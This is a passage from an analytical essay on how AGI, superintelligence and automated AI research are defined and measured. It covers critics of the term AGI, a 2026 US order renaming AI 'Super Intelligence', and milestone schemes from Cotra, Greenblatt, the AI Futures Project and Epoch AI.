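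4. **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives decide what the field pursues. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry bet on expert systems. Today, researchers earn money and prestige from top benchmark scores that may reveal little about how a model performs in real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary of Chollet's ARC tests for this reason.
5. **Generality debt.** Programmers talk of "technical debt" when they take a shortcut that will cost them more work later. Similarly, a developer who promises a system for any task can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, and a product for everything doesn't have any.
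6. **Normalised exclusion.** The people whom AI will affect have little say in its goals. Journalists often repeat claims that AI will replace the experts in some field without asking any of those experts. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of the big companies, so they have little influence either.

Most of these problems would remain if people stopped using the word AGI. Researchers chased benchmark scores before anyone was excited about AGI, and they would keep doing so without it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the problems worse, and they support this with examples, not by comparing research done in the name of AGI with other research. The illusion of consensus is an exception because it comes directly from the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a clear example from 2023, when a research team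 claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as AGI.

The obvious reply is to define AGI better, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this reply seriously. They credit Morris and colleagues with making disagreements about goals and risks explicit, and they admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. Later in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published their ten-ability score, which addresses much of the second trap because it is specific enough for others to check and criticise.

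Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still reject this reply, for three reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, but the group wants researchers to pursue many specific goals and to spread computing power more evenly among them. Second, they think AGI has a cultural significance that no definition can remove. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound useful for almost anything, so interested parties can use them to promise a utopia or warn of a catastrophe and ask for more money or power. Third, they think that if the field must have one goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

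The first reason is an argument against AGI as a goal, but it barely weakens the case for AGI as a milestone, because people can forecast an event without wanting it, as seismologists do with earthquakes. The last reason is the weakest. The paper's first recommendation is to be highly specific, yet "benefiting human beings" is less specific than any definition of AGI in use.

Their point about cultural significance is much harder to answer, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra supports it. Better definitions were available by then, since the ten-ability score had been public for nearly a year and Levels of AGI for almost three. But the people with the largest audiences didn't use them. As the AGI Society points out, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived without specifying a definition, a test or a threshold.

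### Who gains from a vague term?

Some critics think this vagueness persists because it is useful. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that it lets technology companies collect billions in investment and public money without being accountable for the results. They say promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge data centre project that Donald Trump announced with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. They also partly blame such promises for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed that year.

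The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate by arguing that people weren't going to organise to solve climate change anyway, so AGI was the best hope. Almost any harm looks small beside a benefit that large. The institute argues that people who promised earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, while people who make promises about AGI often don't. It also thinks that talk of AGI shifts authority away from people who understand the problem, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, and towards people who understand AI.

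These critics are right about the incentives, but people used the term AGI for years when there was very little money in it. The AI Now Institute also relies on the term when it cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result counts against the companies' promises only if the researchers and the companies meant roughly the same thing by "AGI".

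Some of the promises have also held up better than Hanna and Bender expected. In June 2025 they listed "doing science autonomously" among the things people wrongly expected from programs that predict words. Fifteen months later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They also cited a suggestion by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that AI could solve homelessness, and there has been no comparable progress on that.

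The complaint about accountability still holds. The AI Now Institute compares the pursuit of AGI with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The institute says the initiative failed even on its own terms, but it did at least have goals it could be judged against. If a company raises money to build AGI and never says what that means, nobody can show that it failed. A legislator who hears that AGI is coming could reasonably refuse to discuss it further until the speaker defines it.

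### The case for keeping it

A vague word can still be useful. Toner gives love, justice and freedom as examples. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention privacy, which some scholars call an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie used that phrase for ideas that rival groups apply differently, each knowing that the others disagree. On this view, the argument over what privacy means is healthy, because it lets people adapt the idea as technology changes.

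AGI could perhaps work the way privacy does in law. Privacy laws define something narrower, such as personal data, and attach duties to that rather than to privacy itself. If AGI followed this model, it would remain the name of a subject, and the milestones would be more specific. Toner accepts that vagueness suits some uses. For example, people say "AGI-pilled" to describe someone who thinks AI will soon be very good and very important, and the expression would be worse if it were precise.

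Todd made a stronger defence in early 2026, arguing that people who say the question "Do we have AGI?" has no answer often haven't picked a definition. He tried four definitions, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Hendrycks and colleagues, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose definition requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The answer was no under all four. The answers have become less certain since Astra, mainly because nobody has run the tests, a problem much easier to fix than a meaningless term.

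Todd also worries about the effects of loosening the definition of AGI. If people hear that AGI is already here and see life going on much as before, they may decide that it was never a big deal and be less ready to listen to warnings about systems that meet stricter definitions. This is a good reason to object when a company announces AGI early, but it could equally be a reason to give those warnings without using the term "AGI".

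Familiarity is a weaker reason to keep the term "AGI" than it seems. Officials and executives use it, but Todd reports that only about 10% of the public, and only 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, seemed to know what the letters stand for, so most people have nothing to unlearn. However, he also notes that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI", and that "transformative AI" never caught on. If specialists switched to a more precise term, it's possible that nobody else would adopt it.

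The best reason to keep AGI as a milestone is that breadth matters, and narrow measures miss it. Narayanan expects people to stay employed partly because jobs are bundles of tasks, and workers move to the ones AI can't yet do. For example, Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Workers can only adapt this way while AI has gaps. AI could score 100% on a coding benchmark and we still wouldn't know whether programmers had other tasks to move to, but we might learn that from a measure of breadth. So although Narayanan wants to drop AGI as a milestone, his own optimism about jobs depends on AI not being that general.

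Some people doubt that general intelligence is a real property. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) discusses a talk by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that human intelligence isn't truly general, and that Legg and Hutter called it "far too limited" to serve as the standard.

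Both points may be correct without much weakening the case for keeping AGI as a milestone. One can count the kinds of paid work a system can do without believing that a single faculty explains them all, which is presumably why the reply to Vallor treats AGI as an economic term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* raises a more serious objection, that AI doesn't need to be general to be groundbreaking and powerful. Someone who watches only for breadth could miss a narrow system that has very large effects.

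At least one critic has changed sides. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, says he was wrong to rant about AGI being a distraction from making models do useful things. He was impressed by the prospect of running a hundred copies of a model together, some of them working against each other. But he had to add "jagged" and "operational" to the term before he could say that AGI had arrived. People who keep "AGI" will probably have to keep adding adjectives like these, and much of the meaning will come from the adjectives.

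### Which objections apply to any replacement?

Replacing "AGI" with another term wouldn't end disputes over meaning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the same kind of disagreement over "superintelligence" and "human-level AI", and Narayanan finds it over "recursive self-improvement". If a company said that its AI had built its own successor, it might mean that a model had suggested many small changes and a program had kept the ones that worked, a kind of tuning that researchers have automated for years. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. A government that planned for AI to replace researchers and got automated tuning instead would have wasted a great deal of effort.

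Companies would also have the same incentives if AGI were dropped as a milestone. At the Stargate announcement, the head of SoftBank, Masayoshi Son, promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow, so he was already using both terms to promote the project. In August 2025 Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term", and the technology site Gizmodo linked this to OpenAI's new habit of talking about AI that could do research autonomously. About a year later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Companies will use whichever term suits them at the time, and "automated researcher" can attract investors as well as "AGI" can.

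Slow adoption is also a problem for most milestones based on capability. Narayanan points out that even a superintelligence would need clinical trials to develop a cancer treatment, and those can take 10 to 15 years. This is less of a problem for research automation, at least at first, because the lab that builds the system is also the first to use it.

Two objections apply more strongly to AGI than to research automation. AGI covers almost every mental ability, so a system that is good at some tasks and poor at others can meet one definition and fail another. This is less of a problem for research automation, which covers a single, though complicated, line of work. The term "automated AI research" also has less cultural baggage. It doesn't suggest a machine that will cure cancer or fix the climate, so a listener who wants to know how it would do either has to ask. "Superintelligence" lacks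 this advantage because it raises even higher expectations than AGI.

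## Superintelligence as a replacement term

"Superintelligence" raises higher expectations than "AGI" because people define it by comparison with the best humans, or with all of them, while many definitions of AGI require only the level of an ordinary adult or a skilled worker. The usual reference is still Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could, because they aren't intellects and are much worse than one person at some things, such as holding a conversation. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* says that even an excellent chess program doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess.

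The book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees. Ben Goertzel's reservation about GPT-6 Astra was that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That wouldn't rule out speed superintelligence, but Astra doesn't qualify because it can't do everything he can.

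### AGI first, superintelligence later

For decades people expected AGI to arrive before superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In his book, Bostrom starts from AI at about the human level and considers how long the step to superintelligence would take, from minutes to decades. OpenAI kept to the same order in 2023, when it described superintelligence as dramatically more capable than even AGI. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it.

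Jagged capabilities disrupt this order because AI becomes superhuman at some tasks before people agree that AGI has arrived. Someone who plans to start worrying about superintelligence only once AGI is complete may have the order backwards.

### Companies and campaigners

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They announced that superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, but didn't define it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever described something like a brilliant teenager who knows very little but can learn to do any job. That is close to François Chollet's idea of general intelligence, so Sutskever's threshold for superintelligence is roughly the same as ARC Prize's threshold for AGI.

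Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. The next month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that superintelligence, which the company defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", was now in sight. This definition is as strict as Bostrom's. But Zuckerberg also used the term for something a fairly good assistant could do, in a published letter promising everyone "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends.

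Microsoft uses the word more loosely. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and works in people's interests. He favoured systems built for particular problems, such as those in medicine. Earlier that year Microsoft had presented a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence". The system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without colleagues or textbooks averaged 20%. An AI that beat every doctor at diagnosis but could do nothing else might count as a medical superintelligence, but like the chess program, it would not meet Bostrom's definition.

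Campaigners need the strict meaning of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People with such different views could sign partly because they were objecting to something distant and extreme, and could still disagree about existing AI.

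### Toner's limited case

Toner recommends "superintelligence" only for saying that AI still has a long way to go. She would be just as happy with "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", but she thinks "superintelligence" is the simplest option if people want a single term.

She wants people who predict a phase change to name the event they expect instead of calling it "superintelligence". Full research automation is one of her examples. The others are AI as adaptable as people, which could destroy jobs permanently; AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and so could do without humans; and AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally. These events could be years apart and would call for quite different responses, but "superintelligence" doesn't distinguish between them.

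In a footnote, Toner qualifies even the purpose she allows for the term. Superintelligence is far from present systems as a concept, she writes, but "who knows how far away it is in time". She also passes on Ajeya Cotra's complaint that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" bore people and mean different things to different readers. Definitions of superintelligence are full of such phrases. Toner would rather describe something vivid, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, or probes leaving for other stars at close to the speed of light. She prefers energy to economic statistics because some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge changes that the statistics might not show.

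Toner's case still holds for the systems of late 2026, as long as the definition of superintelligence includes "practically every field". Some of these systems exceed experts in mathematics and computer security. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did what no mathematician had managed, and scientific creativity is one of the fields Bostrom listed. He also listed wisdom and social skills, and neither Astra's results on work tasks nor the AI-run shop in San Francisco is much evidence of either. AI is now very close to superintelligence in some fields and still far from it in others.

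Without those words it fails, because AI has been superhuman at Go for a decade. The start-up Harmonic already describes its goal as "mathematical superintelligence", and after Navier–Stokes someone could reasonably argue that it exists. Adding an adjective like "mathematical" or "medical" makes the claim clearer but also gets people used to hearing that some kind of superintelligence is already here. A commenter on Toner's post was less hopeful about the word than she was and saw "weird, bad and misleading definitions" of it starting to appear, and the US government soon gave it the broadest definition yet.

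### How the US government renamed AI

On 19 September 2026 President Trump complained on Truth Social that the words "artificial intelligence" were inaccurate and "very ineloquent". He asked his followers there and on X to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". "Superior" won on both sites with about 41% of the vote, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). Three days later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would switch to "the much more accurate term 'super'", which hadn't been among the choices, and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then held another poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 voters preferred "super" to "superior".

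Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks how the order is carried out, quotes its central clause: the executive branch must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, and "will not acknowledge the usage of" those terms "in any applicable setting". The rule covers letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*.

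The order uses the definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The definition sets no minimum level of performance. It presumably covers the chess program that Bostrom excluded, as well as spam filters and programs that detect credit card fraud, which Toner uses as examples of narrow AI.

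This may be temporary. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, along with any changes to how existing laws define AI. A demanding definition would restore some of the word's meaning, but it would leave agencies without a name for the ordinary AI they now have to call SI.

Trump's stated reason was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc reports that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds a second reason, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. These objections to "artificial" don't justify calling ordinary software, such as a spam filter, "super". Tech Times UK cites Axios as saying it is unclear whether Trump knew he was invoking an existing technical concept. In a television interview broadcast on 8 November, he objected to the old word but also gave a reason for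 the new one: "'cause it really is super intelligence."

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are to take part (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Inside the Suits, Clayton shares the leadership with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

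A reader who knew only the older meaning might think the US had created a body to prepare for machines far smarter than people. Under the order's definition, the body deals with all kinds of AI. The announcement came without a published order or memorandum, so readers had no official text in which to check which meaning was intended.

Trump's announcement also referred to an accord on super intelligence with technology companies. Stanciuc treated the signatures of six executives, including Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as part of the executive order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the executives signed a separate accord. This is more likely, because an executive order needs only the president's signature.

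#### Who has adopted the term

Agencies changed their language within weeks. On 2 October, the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, it was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the country's voluntary AI standards, said it was updating its communications. The fact sheet also applies the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies".

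The order binds only the executive branch, but some technology executives have also adopted its terminology. Elon Musk wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was acing accounting tests, and Michael Dell advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Zuckerberg and Musk both replaced "AI" with the new term on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, according to a CNBC report that Tom's Guide discusses in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*. If Zuckerberg now tells investors that Meta is spending more on superintelligence, he could mean AI that surpasses people in every way, as he defined it earlier, or the software that chooses advertisements.

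Trump wants to go further, and in October he promised to ban the old term from "all relevant documents, and everything else". On 28 November he criticised the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for using it, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its headline goes well beyond what the order does.

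### Is it repeating AGI's history?

"AGI" stopped referring to something distant after about 20 years, because AI improved until it met some definitions of the term. "Superintelligence" is now starting to sound less distant too, but because people have begun to apply the word to the AI they already have. In this case, the US government went from an online poll to an executive order in only ten days.

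| Who uses the word | What it covers | Does AI of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Much smarter than the best humans in practically every field | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Surpasses human intelligence in every way | No |
| October 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Microsoft | Very advanced AI under human control, often for one field | Arguably, in some fields |
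| US executive order | Any system that existing law defines as AI | Yes, including very simple systems |

Informed people who accept any of the three strict definitions should agree that superintelligence hasn't arrived, whereas informed people currently disagree about AGI. But this agreement depends on AI being far from meeting the definitions. As AI gets closer, people will have to decide how many fields count as "practically every" field and how much better counts as "much smarter", just as they now argue about "most economically valuable work".

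The government's usage has already weakened this agreement. On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). In the government's usage, that sounds like a ban on all AI. Lawyers can manage this by defining their terms, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that may or may not refer to the same systems. But voters who hear both on the news don't get definitions. Writing the official term as two words doesn't help, because the two spellings sound the same, and the summary above Dickey's own article prints the government's term as "superintelligence".

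Superintelligence is harder to observe than AGI. Google DeepMind's proposed tests place an AI within the range of human scores, so they can't show how far it surpasses the best person. Mathematicians can get around this because a computer can check a proof that no human could have found. Nobody has a similar check for wisdom. If an AI gave better advice on running a country than any human adviser, that might not be obvious for years.

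Superintelligence clearly passes the test of importance, at least in the strict sense. It does worst on warning because, in the older sequence, an intelligence explosion produces it, so anyone who waits for it will have missed the explosion. A system could also be dangerous or transform an industry without being better than people at everything. One that is superhuman only at breaking into computers would already be a serious problem.

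The damage from the renaming may not last. A later president can revoke the order, and researchers have kept the older meaning. A decree can change a website's title in a month, but it can't make people forget what a word used to mean. Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, asks whether names for technology should come from consensus or decree. "AGI" spread by something like consensus rather than decree, and it still ended up meaning too many things.

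The strict meaning can still describe where AI could be heading, and campaigns can use it to say what they oppose without settling every detail. But it can't be the only threshold in a law, because a ban that took effect when superintelligence appeared would already have failed. Legislators would have to specify an earlier stage at which developers must stop.

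## What counts as automating AI research and development

AI that can do AI research is an obvious candidate for that earlier stage, but people define it in several ways. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and was progressing towards an "automated AI researcher". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company uses "research intern" for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system does part of the work, but people still decide what to work on. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43% probability that the announcement met a milestone requiring an "autonomous" system, citing deep ambiguity.

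Ajeya Cotra, who debated the pace of AI with Narayanan, thinks definitions matter more as a milestone gets closer. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple how long they expect it to take.

### Cotra's thresholds

Cotra starts with farming, where harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, but by 100% without farm workers, because the machines need people to run them. She says the same has always been true of every major sector of the economy, and she names three thresholds that a sector could cross as its machines improve.

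Automation of AI research and development reaches adequacy when machines can keep the work going without people, even if they do it badly. At parity, losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people would. At supremacy, the work would go faster without people. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person working with a chess program can draw against another program, but only by deferring to their own program on every move.

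Cotra's definition of full research automation falls between parity and supremacy. She counts research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, puts the threshold at a slowdown of about 5%.

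Cotra first gave the 25% definition on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, where she also described what working under full automation might be like. People would set broad goals that would normally take several researchers years, and teams of thousands of AI agents would run dozens of experiments to achieve them. So a company could meet her definition while people still worked there and chose its goals, provided it could nearly manage without them.

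Suppose a company's researchers, working without AI, could always improve its models by 10 points a year on some index. The table shows this company as its AI gets better.

| Stage | Points a year, people and AI together | AI alone | People alone | Loss if the people leave | Loss if the AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 15 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 33% |
| Adequacy | 20 | 1 | 10 | 95% | 50% |
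| Parity | 30 | 12 | 10 | 60% | 67% |
| Cotra's 25% line | 60 | 46 | 10 | 23% | 83% |
| Greenblatt's 5% line | 100 | 96 | 10 | 4% | 90% |
| Supremacy | 200 | 204 | 10 | None (2% gain) | 95% |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and AI make each other more productive. Parity comes when AI alone overtakes people alone, but at that point this company would still lose 60% of its progress if its staff left. Companies would therefore still need researchers when AI research reached parity.

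The company also doubles its speed between parity and the 25% line, though that might not take long. In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra writes that she expects parity and the 25% line at similar times.

Adequacy is hard to notice, since no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it. When Cotra proposed the thresholds, she thought that AI hadn't reached adequacy and that agents left to themselves would get stuck and halt progress within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it.

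Cotra's 25% definition removes the "technical staff", while Greenblatt's version of parity removes everyone who can program or has done machine learning research, so a company couldn't meet it by having its managers write code. Cotra's parity compares losing the people with losing AI agents, but Greenblatt's compares it with going back to the AI of 2020, which is a bigger loss. Neither Cotra nor Greenblatt specifies how long the company must go without these people. In the first few days after they left, training runs already under way would continue, and progress might hardly slow.

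### Greenblatt's levels

Greenblatt also has a measure, labour acceleration, for AI that is still far from replacing anyone. It is how much faster a company's employees would have to work without the AI to be as useful as they are with it. If having the AI is as useful as having every employee work three times as fast, Greenblatt calls it a "3x AI".

He fixes a few conditions so that people can compare answers. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt. "Without the AI" means with only the systems that were publicly available in January 2023. For example, a company that pays $400 million in salaries would get $400 million worth of AI assistance. If its managers would be just as happy to give up that assistance and have the same employees finish each five-day job in under two days, the company has roughly a 3x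 AI.

A 3x AI doesn't necessarily triple the speed of progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Greenblatt prefers to measure labour for this reason. Two companies could have equally capable AI but different numbers of chips, and progress might speed up much less at the one with fewer chips.

Greenblatt's measure counts only work that employees might otherwise do. One reader objected that companies might not have been able to train the first reasoning models without using other AI systems, in which case a fairly old model might already have more than doubled labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant AI accelerating the kind of work employees typically do. That answers the objection, but it also means that AI could become essential to research in ways no employee was and still not reach a higher level on his measure.

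Labour acceleration becomes less useful once people have nothing left to contribute, so Greenblatt defines a separate level, top-human-expert-dominating AI. Such a system beats the best experts at nearly every remote task, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. He first required it to cost half as much as a person, but dropped this because wages would fall and computing prices would rise once AI could do the work.

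Even the best general expert has to learn the specifics of a particular job. A reader pointed out that a specialized engineer in the chip supply chain might know things that an AI could learn in a month but wouldn't know at first. Greenblatt now excludes such narrow experience. He also wishes he had included full research automation as a separate level, probably below this one, because an AI might have to overcome weaknesses such as poor vision to beat experts at everything, but could perhaps do AI research without overcoming them.

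### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project has done roughly what Toner recommends. According to a footnote in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group has basically abandoned the term AGI, except as a vague name for a bundle of milestones, and defines more precise milestones instead. The first covers the automation of coding, and the second that of AI research as a whole.

An automated coder can do all of a leading AI company's coding. Specifically, if someone sent it back to the present, it would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders without any AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says more simply that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to Cotra's parity, applied only to coding.

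A superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an automated coder and also have excellent research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If a company has 500 researchers of varying ability, the AI must show as much taste as the company would have if all 500 were as good as the best one, using 1% of the company's computing power. The project says such a system would make all human researchers obsolete, so this is a much stricter standard than parity.

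The project also has its own version of expert-dominating AI, which could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Greenblatt thinks this is probably weaker than the project intended, because he would also require the AI to beat the best experts in every reasonably important area of research, and the remaining 5% of jobs could include some of those areas. The project's shorter wording, "virtually all cognitive tasks", has the opposite problem. One reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, when 99% of that speed is much harder to reach than 98%.

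Another reader objected that the automated coder is defined by a choice no company will ever face, between laying off every engineer and giving up AI. Both would be disastrous, so people who disagreed about which was worse couldn't settle it by looking at what happened. The AI Futures Project acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since all the alternatives it had considered seemed worse. A third reader suggested using the point at which spending on AI reaches some fraction of the payroll. Anyone with the company's accounts could check that, but spending also depends on the price of computing, and high spending wouldn't show that the AI could work without engineers.

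Members of the AI Futures Project have disagreed widely about what time horizon an automated coder would need. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At 80% success, one forecaster's median estimate was one year, and another's was 125 years. Part of the disagreement was about how to count the time for tasks that many people do in parallel. In a later update, the project acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. One forecaster thinks an automated coder corresponds to about a 20-fold speed-up, compared with about twofold at the time of the update.

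### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks involved in about 1,000 American jobs, which economists use to study automation. Its task descriptions are far too broad for tracking the automation of AI R&D. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

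Epoch's "Run" category covers carrying out training runs and operating finished models, including monitoring the runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch's researchers split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They gave more detail on tasks that need research taste, because people seem to disagree about it.

They then rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies their scale to a made-up example, watching a training run for faults.

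| Rating | What AI contributes | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Engineers watch the graphs and fix faults themselves |
| 1 | Occasional convenience | An engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | AI sorts the logs, and an engineer works out what went wrong |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | AI diagnoses each fault and writes a fix when an engineer asks |
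| 4 | Does most of the task under supervision | AI finds the fault and prepares a restart, and an engineer approves it |
| 5 | Does everything with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault at 3 a.m. and restarts the run, and nobody wakes up |

Epoch's researchers call the ratings "quite subjective", and Epoch AI notes that the newsletter that published them gives its authors' views, not those of the whole organisation. But the list is useful even without the ratings. Companies could ask their researchers how much AI helps with each task, or sort records of AI use by task, and outsiders could then compare companies.

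### Where the definitions fall short

Nobody can directly observe whether a company has reached parity, because that would mean running the same company twice, once without its staff and once without its AI. The 25% and 5% lines, the automated coder and labour acceleration have the same problem, since they all compare a real company with a hypothetical one. A company could run a smaller test by giving agents their own research project for three months while a human team worked on the same problem. This would give decent evidence about adequacy, but the agents could still borrow tools and ideas from the people around them. Supremacy would be easier to spot, because companies would save money and move faster by leaving people out.

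Epoch's ratings avoid this problem, since the people who do the work can rate it as it is now. But counting automated tasks doesn't show how much the remaining tasks slow the work. Suppose AI does 54 of 60 tasks instantly, while researchers still do the other six, which used to take half their time. AI would have automated 90% of the tasks, but the researchers would finish their work only twice as fast.

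Hours of work can also be a misleading measure of automation. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who expected AI to automate coding and debugging sooner than choosing research directions. Choosing directions takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. One interviewee stressed that automation could affect progress much more, or much less, than one would expect from the hours it saved.

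Greenblatt ran into this kind of bottleneck when he left AI agents to work with little supervision. On large software projects whose results were easy to check, they did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, they made between a few days and just over a week of progress, mostly because they weren't very good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. Redwood Research published these results in early 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. Even so, a list that gave both kinds of work equal weight would hide the difference between them.

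Some of the schemes are also based on the assumption that AI will need roughly the skills that people have. The clearest example is the milestone of AI that beats experts at virtually everything, which has the same problem with jagged capabilities as AGI. Greenblatt's own extreme hypothetical shows why that bar may be too high. If AI could do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but were no better than before at anything else, he thinks AI research would accelerate massively, perhaps through huge numbers of small experiments. Such a system wouldn't beat experts at virtually everything, and it might still rate low on much of Epoch's list.

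Epoch's researchers recognise this risk. For example, an AI might never need to write a memo summarising its findings if it could share them with other AI systems another way. Cotra's thresholds and Greenblatt's 5% line work better for unfamiliar methods because they depend only on how fast research progresses.

### Is research automation less vague than AGI?

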